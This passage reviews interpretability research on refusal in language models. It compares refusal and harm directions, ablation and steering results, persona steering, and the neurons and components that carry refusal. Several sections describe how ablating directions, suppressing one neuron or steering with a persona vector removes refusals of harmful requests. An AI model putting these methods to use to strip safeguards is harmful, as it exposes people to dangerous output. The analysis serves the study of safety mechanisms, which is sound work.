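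In Qwen3 8B, ablating the difference in means gave a compliance rate of 7%. Ablating one of the classifier's directions gave 20%, and ablating five gave 73%. Winninger reran the cone search of Wollschläger and colleagues on the same model, and ablating the five-dimensional cone it found gave 34%. Ablating up to ten random directions did not change the refusal rate, so general damage to the model does not explain these results.

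The extra directions mostly fail to induce refusal. When Winninger added each direction to harmless prompts, the first induced refusal. The second did so for some prompts but soon made the model produce nonsense, and the third to fifth had little or no effect. Ablating the others without the first was also much less effective. This suggests one main direction and several lesser ones, each of which contributes to removing refusal but does not reliably cause it alone. Winninger acknowledges that an implementation error could explain this asymmetry.

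Winninger suggests that larger models encode refusal in more dimensions, since the difference in means gave a compliance rate of 80% in the smallest Qwen3 model and 6% in the 14-billion-parameter one. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because Wollschläger and colleagues obtained a 76% compliance rate with one direction in Qwen2.5 14B, which is just as large. The reasoning that Qwen3 models write before replying can affect refusal, but the small Qwen3 models write it too. The two papers also use different prompts and judges, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 70 percentage points. One direction seems to be insufficient in the larger Qwen3 models because of something about how they learned to refuse.

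### Eleven kinds of refusal

The directions discussed so far all concern harmful requests. Joad and colleagues took eleven sets of prompts from four public collections. Seven concern content: general safety, hate speech, crime, inappropriate topics, unqualified professional advice, a second set of harmful requests, and prompts from XSTest. The other four contain requests that are incomplete, have no determinate answer, exceed the model's abilities, or treat it as a person. For each set, they computed a difference in means against harmless prompts.

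In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and crime were close, at 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and XSTest were almost orthogonal, at −0.06. Directions from separate samples of the same kind of prompt had similarities of about 0.97 or more, so sampling noise does not explain the differences. The eleven directions fell into two clusters, which matched the division between content and the other four kinds.

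A similarity of 0.5 is substantial overlap, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions nearly always have a similarity close to zero. Some of the overlap may come from the method, however, because ten of the eleven directions were computed by subtracting an average over the same pool of harmless prompts. Suppose two kinds of refused prompt average (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the harmless prompts average (0, 0, 1). The averages have zero similarity to one another, but subtracting the harmless average from the other two gives (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), whose cosine similarity is 0.5.

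The directions could also differ because their prompts cover different topics. Joad and colleagues found that every set of prompts covers many topics. They also rewrote the prompts behind a direction so that each kept its topic but invited a different kind of refusal. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities and steered Gemma with the new direction, the number of refusals that cited inability rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. For the other five rewritings, the corresponding count changed by between −3 and +7, which could be chance. These results are suggestive but thin evidence that the directions track the reason for refusing independently of topic.

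The usual refusal direction contrasts harmful prompts that the model refuses with harmless prompts that it answers, so the two sets differ in harm as well as refusal. Joad and colleagues removed the difference in harm by contrasting harmless prompts that Gemma refused with harmless prompts that it answered. The resulting direction had a similarity of only about 0.1 to the usual one. If the usual direction represented refusal alone, the two should have been much closer, so it may partly represent harm.

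Even among harmful requests, the number of directions may depend on the extraction method. *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell*, an informal research update, reports two almost orthogonal directions for two categories of harm, found with sparse autoencoders in models of about nine billion parameters. The researchers say they cannot yet prove that the two have different causes.

### Do the directions behave differently?

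Joad and colleagues steered three models, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B, along each direction. They conclude that the directions act like a single control knob, in that steering more strongly along any of them increases refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. However, at the strengths in their main comparison, the models refused nearly everything, so any differences between directions would be hard to see.

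Differences do appear at the lower strengths reported in their appendix. For four of the directions, the table gives the share of prompts that Gemma refused. Strength is the length of the added vector.

| Direction | Strength 30: harmful | Strength 30: harmless | Strength 60: harmful | Strength 60: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the model as a person | 95% | 38% | 100% | 66% |
| Exceeds the model's abilities | 91% | 38% | 95% | 69% |
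| Crime | 98% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| XSTest | 95% | 65% | 100% | 96% |

At strength 30, the crime direction causes many more refusals of harmless prompts than the direction for requests that treat the model as a person. But the second direction has nearly the same effect at strength 60 as the crime direction has at 30. The model refuses 98% of harmful prompts and 66% of harmless ones with the crime direction, and 100% and 66% with the other. The directions therefore reach similar combinations of refusal and over-refusal, but at different strengths. This is better evidence for a single knob than the saturated results are.

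The baseline for these figures is doubtful. Gemma should refuse half of the harmless test prompts without steering, because the researchers chose the prompts that way. When steered towards refusal at strength 10, however, it refused only 20% to 29% of them, and such steering should not make a model refuse less. Comparisons between directions are therefore safer than comparisons with the unsteered model. In one exception to the general pattern, Joad and colleagues steered Qwen along the direction for incomplete requests, and it failed to refuse 60% of the harmful prompts that it normally refuses.

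The directions differ more clearly in the reasons given for refusing. When Gemma was asked how to steal money from an old lady, steering it along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced a reply that it was an AI and could not steal. Steering it along the direction for incomplete requests produced a reply that it did not understand. In a test with 25 harmful prompts, all of Gemma's refusals along the first direction cited its own limitations, and all of those along the general safety direction cited safety or ethics. The separation was weaker in Llama, whose refusals most often cited safety even along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person.

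Joad and colleagues attribute the common effect to a core of sparse autoencoder features shared across kinds of refusal, and the style of refusal to more specialised features. For each of eleven kinds of refusal, they listed the 1,000 features, out of 16,384, that best separated refused from answered prompts. Between 878 and 893 features appeared in all eleven lists, depending on the layer. The specialised features include ones for requests to transcribe audio and requests to predict exact future events.

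The core may be smaller than it appears. An autoencoder activates few features for any one token, so a list of 1,000 features probably includes many that hardly distinguish refused from answered prompts. These features would have nearly equal scores, and if the ranking orders them the same way each time, the same ones will appear in every list. Steering provides better evidence for a shared mechanism, because directions built from only ten features per kind also raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together.

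### Removing one kind of refusal and testing the others

The directions differ more in their effects when ablated than when used for steering. Joad and colleagues pooled prompts from all eleven kinds, ablated one direction at a time, and counted how many refusals flipped to non-refusals. In their main comparison, ablating a mixed direction flipped 69.5% to 87.1% of refusals, depending on the model, while ablating most single-category directions flipped far fewer. The appendix shows where these figures come from.

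| Direction ablated | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven single-category directions (lowest to highest) | 0–14% | 14–40% | 1–92% |
| General safety, as one of the eleven | 2% | 14% | 13% |
| A second direction from the same safety collection | 76% | 61% | 87% |
| Equal mixture of all eleven kinds, average of five samples | 46% | 38% | 35% |
| Figure in the main comparison | 81.1% | 69.5% | 87.1% |

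In the last row, the figures for Gemma and Llama match the best of five samples from a filtered mixture, while the figure for Qwen matches an unmixed direction built only from WildGuardMix, the general safety collection. An equal mixture of the eleven kinds did much worse on average. Llama's results are also less certain because its test prompts were ones that a Qwen model had refused, and Llama may have answered some of them without any ablation.

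Joad and colleagues take the failure of single-category directions in Gemma as strong evidence for several refusal directions, but their two directions from WildGuardMix weaken that inference. They built both from the same number of prompts from the same collection, yet one flipped 2% of Gemma's refusals and the other 76%. Covering only one category cannot explain this gap, so the choice of prompts within a category evidently matters a great deal. A single-category direction may therefore fail because it is a poor estimate rather than because each kind of refusal has its own mechanism.

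The paper's statement that safety refusals collapse under ablation rests on a different experiment, so the low figures do not contradict it. In that experiment, the researchers ablated a separate safety-derived direction and tested each kind of refusal on its own set of prompts. Gemma refused all the harmful prompts in these sets before the ablation. Afterward, it still refused 0% to 15% of the prompts in the seven content sets and 34% to 45% in the other four. The second WildGuardMix direction gave a similar contrast in the pooled test, flipping 96% of Gemma's content refusals and 25% of the others. Both experiments therefore support the conclusion that one well-chosen direction removes most of Gemma's refusals of harmful content but leaves many refusals of requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities.

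The separate experiment is less informative about Llama and Qwen because the researchers reused the prompts that Gemma had refused. A low refusal rate after ablation could partly reflect prompts that Llama or Qwen would have answered anyway.

### What survives of the single-direction account

The claim that one direction can control most refusals of harmful requests holds for many models. In the seven models Wollschläger and colleagues studied, ablating an optimised direction worked barely better than ablating the difference-in-means direction. The claim does not hold for the larger Qwen3 models or for some kinds of refusal.

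Where refusals do share a single direction, the cause may lie partly in the training data. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) proposes that they share it because so many training examples begin with the same words. If each refusal begins with "I", training pushes the activations before the reply towards whatever makes "I" more likely, whether the request concerns fraud or malware. Labunets measures how closely the activation shifts align using stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions over which a set of vectors spreads and equals 1 when all the vectors are parallel. In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, the shifts from the average activation for harmless prompts to the activations for each of 60 harmful prompts had a stable rank of about 1 to 3.

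To test the idea, Labunets trained copies of the model to refuse 40 chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different openings for the refusals. He compared the copies at the point where each first refused at least 60% of the questions. With more varied openings, the stable rank was higher and ablating one direction removed fewer refusals. The experiment covers one small model, and Labunets did not try ablating several directions at once. Still, it suggests that a single dominant direction results from how developers write refusals, and that different training could produce a model without one.

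The refusal direction is not unique. Cones contain other directions with both required properties, and steering along directions for different kinds of refusal has similar effects. These similar effects do not show that the directions represent the same thing. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many geometrically distinct vectors changed behaviour in the same way, in two models and for five traits other than refusal. Researchers therefore cannot learn what a refusal direction represents from its effect on refusals alone.

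## Is recognising harm the same as refusing?

The usual refusal direction may represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two, because the harmful requests used to find it are also the ones that the model refuses. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore studied harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses.

### Requests that separate harm from refusal

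Testing more harmful requests that the model refuses, or harmless ones that it answers, would not help separate harm from refusal, because the two agree on all of them. The informative requests are the harmful ones that the model answers and the harmless ones that it refuses. If the activations form two groups, one for refused harmful requests and one for answered harmless requests, then a harmful request that the model answers will fall in the first group when the activations follow harm and in the second when they follow refusal.

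| Request | Group if activations follow harm | Group if activations follow refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | A | A |
| Harmless, answered | B | B |
| Harmful, answered | A | B |
| Harmless, refused | B | A |

Zhao and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the closing template markers. Models refused harmful requests much less often when these markers were missing, so the researchers suspected that something happens between the two tokens.

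At each token, Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations for refused harmful requests and for answered harmless ones. They then checked which average was closer to the activations for mishandled requests, which were harmful ones the model answered and harmless ones it refused. For example, an activation with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the first average and 0.5 to the second would be grouped with the refused harmful requests. At the last token of the instruction, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, regardless of refusal. At the last token of the prompt, the activations grouped by whether the model refused. The researchers also tried neighbouring tokens, but the last token of the instruction was the only one where both kinds of mishandled request grouped by harm in every model.

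Zhao and colleagues raise another explanation for the grouping at the end of the prompt. The activations there might still follow harm, but the model might have misjudged it. Harmful requests that a model answers probably include a disproportionate number whose harm is hard to recognise. Deciding between the two explanations requires changing the activations.

### Asking a steered model about harm

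Zhao and colleagues computed a harm direction at the last token of the instruction and a refusal direction at the last token of the prompt. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was about 0.1. This is weak evidence that the concepts differ, because a network could represent one concept along different directions at different tokens. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found a similarity of 0.16 in GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, when the refusal direction came from a later token than the harm direction. When both came from the last token of the instruction, the similarity was 0.977, but the two sets of prompts overlapped so much that a high value was almost inevitable. The similarity also depends on the layer. *HARC* (2026), which trains models to couple the two directions, reports that they differ most in the late layers of Llama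 3.1 8B.

Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals cannot distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues devised a test in which the two directions should produce different words. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. A model that treats the request as harmful must then begin with "Certainly", which usually signals compliance.

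For a request to make a cake, the unsteered model answers "No". Adding the harm direction changes the answer to "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction leaves it as "No". For a request to make a bomb, the unsteered model answers "Certainly". Either subtracting the harm direction or adding the refusal direction changes this to "No".

We can learn little about the refusal direction from the cake example, since a vector with no effect would also leave the answer at "No". The bomb example is more informative. If the refusal direction represented harm, adding more of it should make "Certainly" more likely. Instead, the model denies that building a bomb could cause harm, which suggests that the direction promotes negative wording regardless of the question.

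That result also raises a doubt about the name "refusal direction". In the comments on the post version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader pointed out that a model answering "No" to this question has not declined anything. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction seems to promote the tokens that models learn to use when they refuse. They expected that without the two fixed answers, steering would sometimes produce a real refusal and sometimes something like "No". This fits Labunets's evidence that the shared openings of refusals help create a single dominant direction.

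Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test and only partly confirmed the evidence about the harm direction. Adding the direction flipped 33% of the answers in Qwen2.5 14B and 23% in Llama 3.1 8B. But in a stricter comparison against a random vector of equal length, the harm direction flipped none of Llama's answers and pushed them slightly towards "safe". The causal evidence covers only some models, and even in Qwen most answers stayed the same.

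### A detector that ignores refusal

If the harm signal differs from refusal, it might reveal harmful requests that a model is about to answer. Zhao and colleagues used this idea to build a detector called Latent Guard. It takes the activation at the last token of the instruction and classifies the request by which group of earlier requests that activation is closer to. Unlike the Llama Guard 3 8B classifier, it needs no second model.

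The researchers tested Latent Guard and Llama Guard on harmful requests that models answered, including ones disguised to get past safeguards, and on harmless requests that models refused. Latent Guard did about as well as Llama Guard or better. The gap was largest for requests that use persuasion. With Qwen2, Latent Guard classified 75% of these correctly, and Llama Guard 17.8%. Latent Guard's signal barely changed after the researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, so training can remove refusals while leaving the information about harm in place.

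Like any probe, the detector does not show that the model uses this information when it refuses. The detector may also be picking up the wording of harmful requests rather than harm itself. *harmfulness directions in olmo* warns that linear directions can rely on superficial cues, which inflates their apparent accuracy on prompts similar to the training prompts. The persuasion result is some evidence against that explanation, because the persuasion requests are phrased very differently from plain ones.

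### Following both signals through the layers

The comparison of tokens doesn't show which layers are responsible for recognition and refusal. COAI Research's *How Models Say No* (2026) traces both through the 24 layers of GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts model. By layer 7, a probe could distinguish harmful from harmless content with 91% accuracy, but the model's decision to refuse did not settle until around layer 20. Steering induced or suppressed refusals most strongly between about layers 12 and 17, as one would expect if the middle layers connect recognition to refusal.

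COAI Research also found features that were active only on harmful prompts. Removing them eliminated refusals, but adding them to harmless prompts had no effect, even at high strength. In this experiment, the features were necessary for refusal but not sufficient. This seems to conflict with the finding that adding a harm direction causes refusals, but a harm direction computed as a difference in means probably captures more of what distinguishes harmful requests than a handful of features does.

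*SafeDepth* (2026) gives more direct evidence that recognising harm does not guarantee refusal. It studies a model that can skip some of its layers to save computation. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 received a harmful answer even though a probe at layer 20 had classified them as dangerous. In six cases, skipping a single later layer turned a safe refusal into a harmful answer, and in one case, running a layer that the model would have skipped turned a harmful answer into a safe refusal. These seven cases do not show that the layers are specialised for refusal, because the sample is small and skipping a layer removes everything it computes.

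*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) compares the harm and refusal directions at every layer of Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer mixture-of-experts model that handles English and the major Indian languages and writes out its reasoning before replying. The harm direction is the difference in means between malicious prompts and matched harmless ones. The refusal direction comes from a later token, where the model reaches its verdict, and contrasts runs that ended in refusal with runs that ended in compliance.

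The harm direction separated refused from answered requests best in layer 9, where Cohen's *d* was 0.95. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen refused request would have a larger projection onto the harm direction than a randomly chosen answered one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Harm in the middle layers is therefore related to refusal but far from decisive.

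The change that accompanies refusal was nearly orthogonal to the harm direction. Their cosine similarity, averaged across languages, stayed within about ±0.1 at every layer. The length of this change grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18, the last layer. Some of this growth may reflect scale rather than refusal, because activations tend to get longer in later layers and are unusually long at layer 18. The angle between the directions does not depend on length.

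Since orthogonal directions can still interact, Kompella and Mahajan also tested for a causal link between them. When they added the harm direction at layer 10 in a single pass through the network, refusal words became more likely at that layer, but the effect disappeared before the output. When they added it again at every generated token, the model refused 65% of the malicious requests it had previously answered and only 4% of the harmless ones. With a random vector of the same length, it refused about 13% of the malicious requests. In a separate comparison of layers, the harm direction restored 93% of refusals at layer 8 and 29% at layer 14.

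The harm signal can cause refusal in Sarvam-30B if it persists while the model writes. Part of the effect may pass through the written reasoning, as it did in the DeepSeek model that Yang and colleagues steered. Kompella and Mahajan did not test the generation effect in a second model. Adding the refusal direction worked in at most one of five attempts. This test was very small, but it shows how a direction can distinguish refusals well without being a good way to cause them.

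The same study offers an explanation for why models refuse less reliably in some languages. At layer 11, the harm directions for English and the Indian languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so Sarvam-30B represents harm similarly in all of them. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the failures arise later, when the model turns this information into a reply. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues for the same explanation.

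### What chat training adds

A base model has not learned to refuse, so comparing it with its chat version can show which of the two signals comes from chat training. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, made this comparison for 18 pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They measured recognition with probes on the output of each attention module and feed-forward network. To measure refusal, they converted the residual stream at each layer into token scores, as if it were the last layer, and computed

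*R* = log Σ exp(scores of refusal tokens) − log Σ exp(scores of compliance tokens).

If a feed-forward network raises *R* from 1 to 3 on harmful prompts but from 1 to 1.5 on harmless ones, it contributes 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 units of refusal specific to harm.

Weng and colleagues could already read harm from the base models, and chat training did not systematically make it easier to read. But chat training did increase the feed-forward networks' contribution to refusal in all 18 pairs, and it moved that contribution towards the output. The last quarter of the layers accounted for a median of 23% of the positive contribution before chat training and 64% after it. In six models that reason in writing, harm remained readable throughout the reasoning, but the strong contribution to refusal appeared only at the start of the answer.

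The refusal measure *R* somewhat favours late layers because it tracks how close the residual stream is to producing certain words. A middle layer could carry a decision to refuse in a form that does not yet resemble any word. The results are therefore clearer evidence of where refusal wording appears than of where the decision to refuse is made.

Reblitz-Richardson reached a similar conclusion about training by studying saved intermediate versions of OLMo-3 7B, an open model. The model's directions for moral content formed before chat training, which then rotated them by about 40 degrees. The refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to the corresponding direction in the base model. By contrast, Arditi and colleagues found that their refusal directions were already present in base models. Differences in the models or prompts could explain this, but neither result suggests that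 models first learn to recognise harm when developers teach them to refuse.

### How harm and refusal can meet in an attention head

An experiment at Anthropic shows one way the two signals combine. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, tested the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 multiple-choice questions with two options each, and it answered all of them correctly. When the researchers put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give.

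To find out why, they looked at the attention heads that normally carry the correct option forward. A head gives every earlier token a score and copies more information from tokens with higher scores. If *x* is the activation at the current token and *y* the activation at an earlier one, then, leaving out some details, the score is

(*W*_Q *x*) · (*W*_K *y*),

where *W*_Q and *W*_K are matrices learned in training. The first product is the query and the second is the key. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) developed a way to explain such scores in terms of features. If *x* is a sum of features *d*ᵢ with coefficients *a*ᵢ, and *y* is a sum of features *e*ⱼ with coefficients *b*ⱼ, the score is the sum over all pairs of

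*a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ (*W*_Q *d*ᵢ) · (*W*_K *e*ⱼ).

Each pair of features raises or lowers the score by a definite amount. On ordinary questions, a query feature for needing an answer combines with a key feature for the correct answer and raises the correct option's score. When the user has stated a harmful intent, the query also contains a feature that Goel and colleagues call "refuse and redirect", which is usually active when the model refuses and suggests something else. This feature combines with key features that detect harm and lowers the score.

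Suppose the usual pair adds 3 to the correct option's score and 1 to the wrong option's, and the harm pair subtracts 2.5 from the correct option's. The correct option then scores 0.5 and the wrong option scores 1, so the head attends more to the wrong option. Removing the refusal feature restores the scores to 3 and 1. In the experiment, steering against this one feature brought accuracy back to 93%. Steering only the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same effect.

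The researchers also found evidence against two other explanations. The statement of intent does not seem to have changed which answer the model represents as correct, because the feature for correct answers stayed stronger on the right option in 93% of cases. A late layer does not seem to have reversed a correct choice either, because the heads would then still have attended more to the right option, and often they did not.

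Strengthening one harm-detection feature on the wrong option restored accuracy to 81%, but weakening it on the correct option did not reliably restore accuracy. In the example, if that feature accounts for only 0.3 of the 2.5 units of harm, weakening it raises the correct option's score from 0.5 to 0.8, still below the wrong option's score of 1. Adding 2.5 units of harm to the wrong option lowers its score to −1.5, so the correct option wins. Goel and colleagues suggest, but have not confirmed, that harm detection may be spread over more features and layers than the refusal feature, which would explain the asymmetry.

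Harm detection and the refusal feature are separate signals that jointly determine one score. Because the coefficients multiply, the interference requires both. However, the experiment measured whether the model picked wrong options, not whether it declined to answer, and the team presents the work as preliminary.

### When a forced letter prevents refusal

Multiple-choice questions can also reduce refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* tests Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on WMDP, a public set of questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Without answer options, the models often refused some of these questions. With the options and an instruction to reply with a single letter, they almost never refused. They also chose the correct letter about as often on questions they refused without the options as on questions they answered without them.

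The instruction affected refusal more than the options did. For questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form, the probability of a token that opens a refusal was about 0.5 with the options alone and about 0.05 when the instruction was added. The researchers also estimated the next token from every layer to see where each kind of reply forms. For open-ended questions, the refusal token gradually became more likely from around layer 11. For multiple-choice questions, the correct letter abruptly became likely between layers 15 and 18, and the refusal token never became likely.

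A refusal feature disrupted Claude 3.5 Haiku's choice of an answer, whereas in Llama the request for a letter seems to have kept refusal from developing. This may be because Haiku's users announced a harmful purpose, while the WMDP questions only ask for facts. Both models chose an option instead of declining, so the multiple-choice format evidently affects whether a refusal signal can lead to a refusal.

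The researchers propose that choosing a letter competes with refusing. When they disabled ten attention heads in Llama that promote the letters, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the refusal token's probability rose from below 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers changed little. But token probabilities add up to one, so some other token had to become more likely when the letter became less likely. Disabling random heads does not control for this, because it barely changed the letter's probability. In Qwen3, the refusal token's probability did not recover.

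At layer 11 in Llama, activations on the open-ended questions had a cosine similarity of about 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction, compared with under 0.04 for the same questions in multiple-choice form and about 0.03 for harmless prompts. The disabled heads were in layers 24 to 31, so they cannot have caused this difference, and the instruction must also act earlier through another mechanism. The study did not measure a separate harm direction, so it is unclear whether the format reduces recognition of harm or only the response to it.

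### Persona and the late layers

The character that a chat model adopts can also affect refusal. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, computed a difference in means between prompts that told the model to be compliant and prompts that told it to be the opposite. Adding this persona direction at layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B lowered refusals on 313 harmful prompts from 97.4% to 1.6%, but the researchers classified 56% of the replies as degenerate, meaning incoherent or otherwise broken, and 42% as having got past refusal. In Qwen2.5 7B, refusals fell from 69% to 32%.

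The persona direction had a cosine similarity of −0.18 to Llama's refusal direction and −0.28 to Qwen's, so most of the added vector did not simply cancel refusal. To find where the persona direction acts, Zhong and Li added the refusal direction back at different layers of Llama. Adding it at layer 14 left refusals at 2.6%, but adding it at layer 22 raised them to 42.8%. Removing the persona direction at layer 20 returned refusals to 96.8%, while removing a random direction at layer 22 had no effect. They conclude that the model still computes a refusal, but the persona prevents the late layers from expressing it.

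The most striking figure, from layer 20, is limited evidence about how persona works. The researchers removed the persona direction immediately after adding it, so behaviour should return almost to normal however persona works. Removing the direction at layer 18 did not undo the addition, and could not have, because the addition came two layers later. The removals at layers 22 and 24 are better evidence. They raised refusals to 85.9% and 49.8% respectively, which suggests that layers after 20 gradually use the added persona signal. Because the researchers always added the vector at layer 20, their results do not rule out an earlier influence of persona. The results also do not show that an unsteered model relies on the persona direction when it decides whether to refuse.

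The failed attempt to restore refusal at layer 14 is hard to interpret too. Llama Guard labelled nearly all the resulting replies unsafe, while another judge found almost nothing harmful in them. Zhong and Li acknowledge that the early addition may have caused a separate failure.

### One process or several?

For harmful requests, the evidence fits a sequence in which the model recognises harm and later layers turn that recognition into a refusal, though two stages of one process can still be separable. Weng and colleagues tested this link directly by altering the output of early attention modules, which shifted the refusal score at the end of the network. When they restored the original outputs of later feed-forward networks, much of that shift disappeared. The early modules therefore influence refusal partly through the later networks.

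Recognising harm is only loosely linked to refusing. Models sometimes answer requests that their activations mark as harmful and refuse requests that their activations mark as harmless. Refusal also depends on more than harm. Reblitz-Richardson copied activations from one request to a closely matched request on the opposite side of a moral judgment. In OLMo-3, copying only the part along the harm direction had about a third of the effect on refusal that copying the full activations had. In Llama 3.1 8B, it had 59% of the full effect, and including other moral content raised this to 85%. The OLMo-3 figure comes from 42 pairs and a model that seldom refuses, but the gap suggests that models differ in what their refusals depend on.

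Models that reason before answering may have a further stage. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* reports three separable directions in GPT-OSS-120B: one for harm, one for refusal and one that affects whether the model relies on its written reasoning. *SAFEx* (2025) proposes that in mixture-of-experts models, some experts detect harmful content and others control the response.

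The late stage may also serve refusals that have little to do with harmful intent. According to the post version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, harm directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do, as one would expect if several kinds of recognition lead to a common response. Goel and colleagues found a hint of the same arrangement outside harmful requests. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the "refuse and redirect" feature also interacts with a feature for lists of medical symptoms. Users often send such lists when they want a diagnosis, and the model refers them to a doctor.

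## Which layers, heads and neurons carry refusal?

Some parts of the network must write the refusal direction into the residual stream, and later parts must turn it into the words of a refusal. Researchers have looked for these parts at scales from whole layers to individual weights. Their answers range from one neuron to nearly half of the components examined, largely because they counted different things and used different tests.

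### Searches from 2024 and 2025

In 2024, several groups published searches for the parts of a language model that carry refusal. Wei and colleagues scored individual weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and separated those that mattered for safety from those that mattered for general usefulness. The safety weights made up about 3% of the total. Li and colleagues looked at whole layers and reported that a few neighbouring layers near the middle of the network distinguish harmful requests from ordinary ones. Zhou and colleagues silenced attention heads and found that Llama 2 7B answered many more harmful requests with just one head silenced.

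In *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), Chen and colleagues compared each neuron's activation in models with and without safety training. They called the neurons that differed most, about 5% of the total, safety neurons. When they copied only these neurons' activations from the safer model into the other one, the other model gained most of the safe behaviour. This tests whether the neurons are sufficient, in a loose sense, whereas silencing a head tests whether that head is necessary. The two results are compatible, because one head can be necessary while a large group of neurons elsewhere is sufficient.

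Chen and colleagues found that safety neurons overlapped substantially with the neurons for helpfulness, though not with those for reasoning. Activating the shared neurons as helpfulness training does made the models less safe, and activating them as safety training does made the models less helpful.

Papers also define "neuron" differently. In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that safety neurons make up less than 1% of all parameters and are mostly in the attention modules. Chen and colleagues counted only neurons in feed-forward networks, so the 5% and the 1% describe different populations. In *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment in Large Language Models*, Kazemi, Chegini and Safi report that suppressing one neuron can get past refusal in seven models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.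 Such a neuron would be a bottleneck for a signal that any number of other parts might produce.

### Which components write the refusal direction?

In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) traced the refusal direction in four models back to individual attention modules and feed-forward networks in earlier layers. They computed each model's direction as a difference in means at the layer where ablating it raised compliance most, which was near the middle of the network. Gemma 2 2B has 13 layers before that point, each with one attention module and one feed-forward network. With the token's starting vector, that makes 2 × 13 + 1 = 27 contributions to the residual stream there.

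Ablating the direction from the stream removes what all 27 have added along it. Siu and colleagues instead ablated it from the outputs of selected components before those outputs joined the stream. Suppose three components add 3, 2 and 1 to the projection, for a total of 6. Ablating the direction from the largest contributor's output leaves 3, provided the other two outputs stay the same.

The researchers started by ablating the direction from every component's output, then exempted components one at a time. They used the projection at the chosen layer as a quick guide to which exemptions were harmless, then measured compliance directly and each time exempted the component that made the least difference. They stopped when any further exemption would have lowered compliance by more than five percentage points. Finally, they ablated the direction only from the exempted components, a test that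 many searches omit.

| Model | Selected components | Share of the total | Effect, relative to ablating the stream | Compliance when ablating only the excluded components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 of 27 | 48.1% | 88.3% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-Mini | 11 of 29 | 37.9% | 96.5% | 3.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 10 of 35 | 28.6% | 100.5% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 11 of 39 | 28.2% | 90.9% | 34.6% |

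In Gemma and Phi, ablating the refusal direction from more than half of the components had almost no effect on refusal, while ablating it from the others had nearly the same effect as ablating it from all of them. Siu and colleagues conclude that an identifiable mechanism assembles the direction and that the model does not encode it diffusely.

Their measurements of each component's contribution are less clear-cut. The selected components supply only 50% to 63% of the refusal direction, and the excluded ones supply the rest. A threshold could turn this modest difference into a sharp difference in behaviour. Suppose a model refuses when the projection exceeds 5, and a harmful request produces a projection of 10, with 6 from the selected components and 4 from the excluded ones. Ablating the selected components leaves 4, so the model answers, while ablating the excluded ones leaves 6, so it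 still refuses. Judging by behaviour alone, only the selected components would seem to matter, even though the others supplied 40% of the projection.

The size of the selected set also depends on how much of the effect the researcher wants to keep. Under different stopping rules and filters, Mistral Small complied with 73% of harmful requests when the set had 7 components, 86% when it had 10 and 91% when it had 14. Siu and colleagues describe compliance as stable to within about five percentage points across their settings, but their figures show it dropping from 89% to 69% in Qwen3 under the loosest filter.

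The set's membership is more stable than its size. Components often tied for the smallest effect, so the team repeated the search, breaking ties at random. Depending on the model, 8 to 12 components appeared in every run and another 3 to 9 appeared in only some. Compliance differed by less than three points between runs of the same model. Each model seems to have a core that the search always finds, plus other components that can replace one another.

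### Attention modules and feed-forward networks contribute differently

The selected sets contain two to five attention modules and seven to nine feed-forward networks. Attention modules make the largest individual contributions to the refusal direction. Several attention modules write along the direction for harmful prompts and write almost nothing, or write against it, for harmless ones. The feed-forward networks mostly write along it for both kinds of prompt. Siu and colleagues suggest that feed-forward networks provide a constant refusal signal, which attention adjusts based on the request's content.

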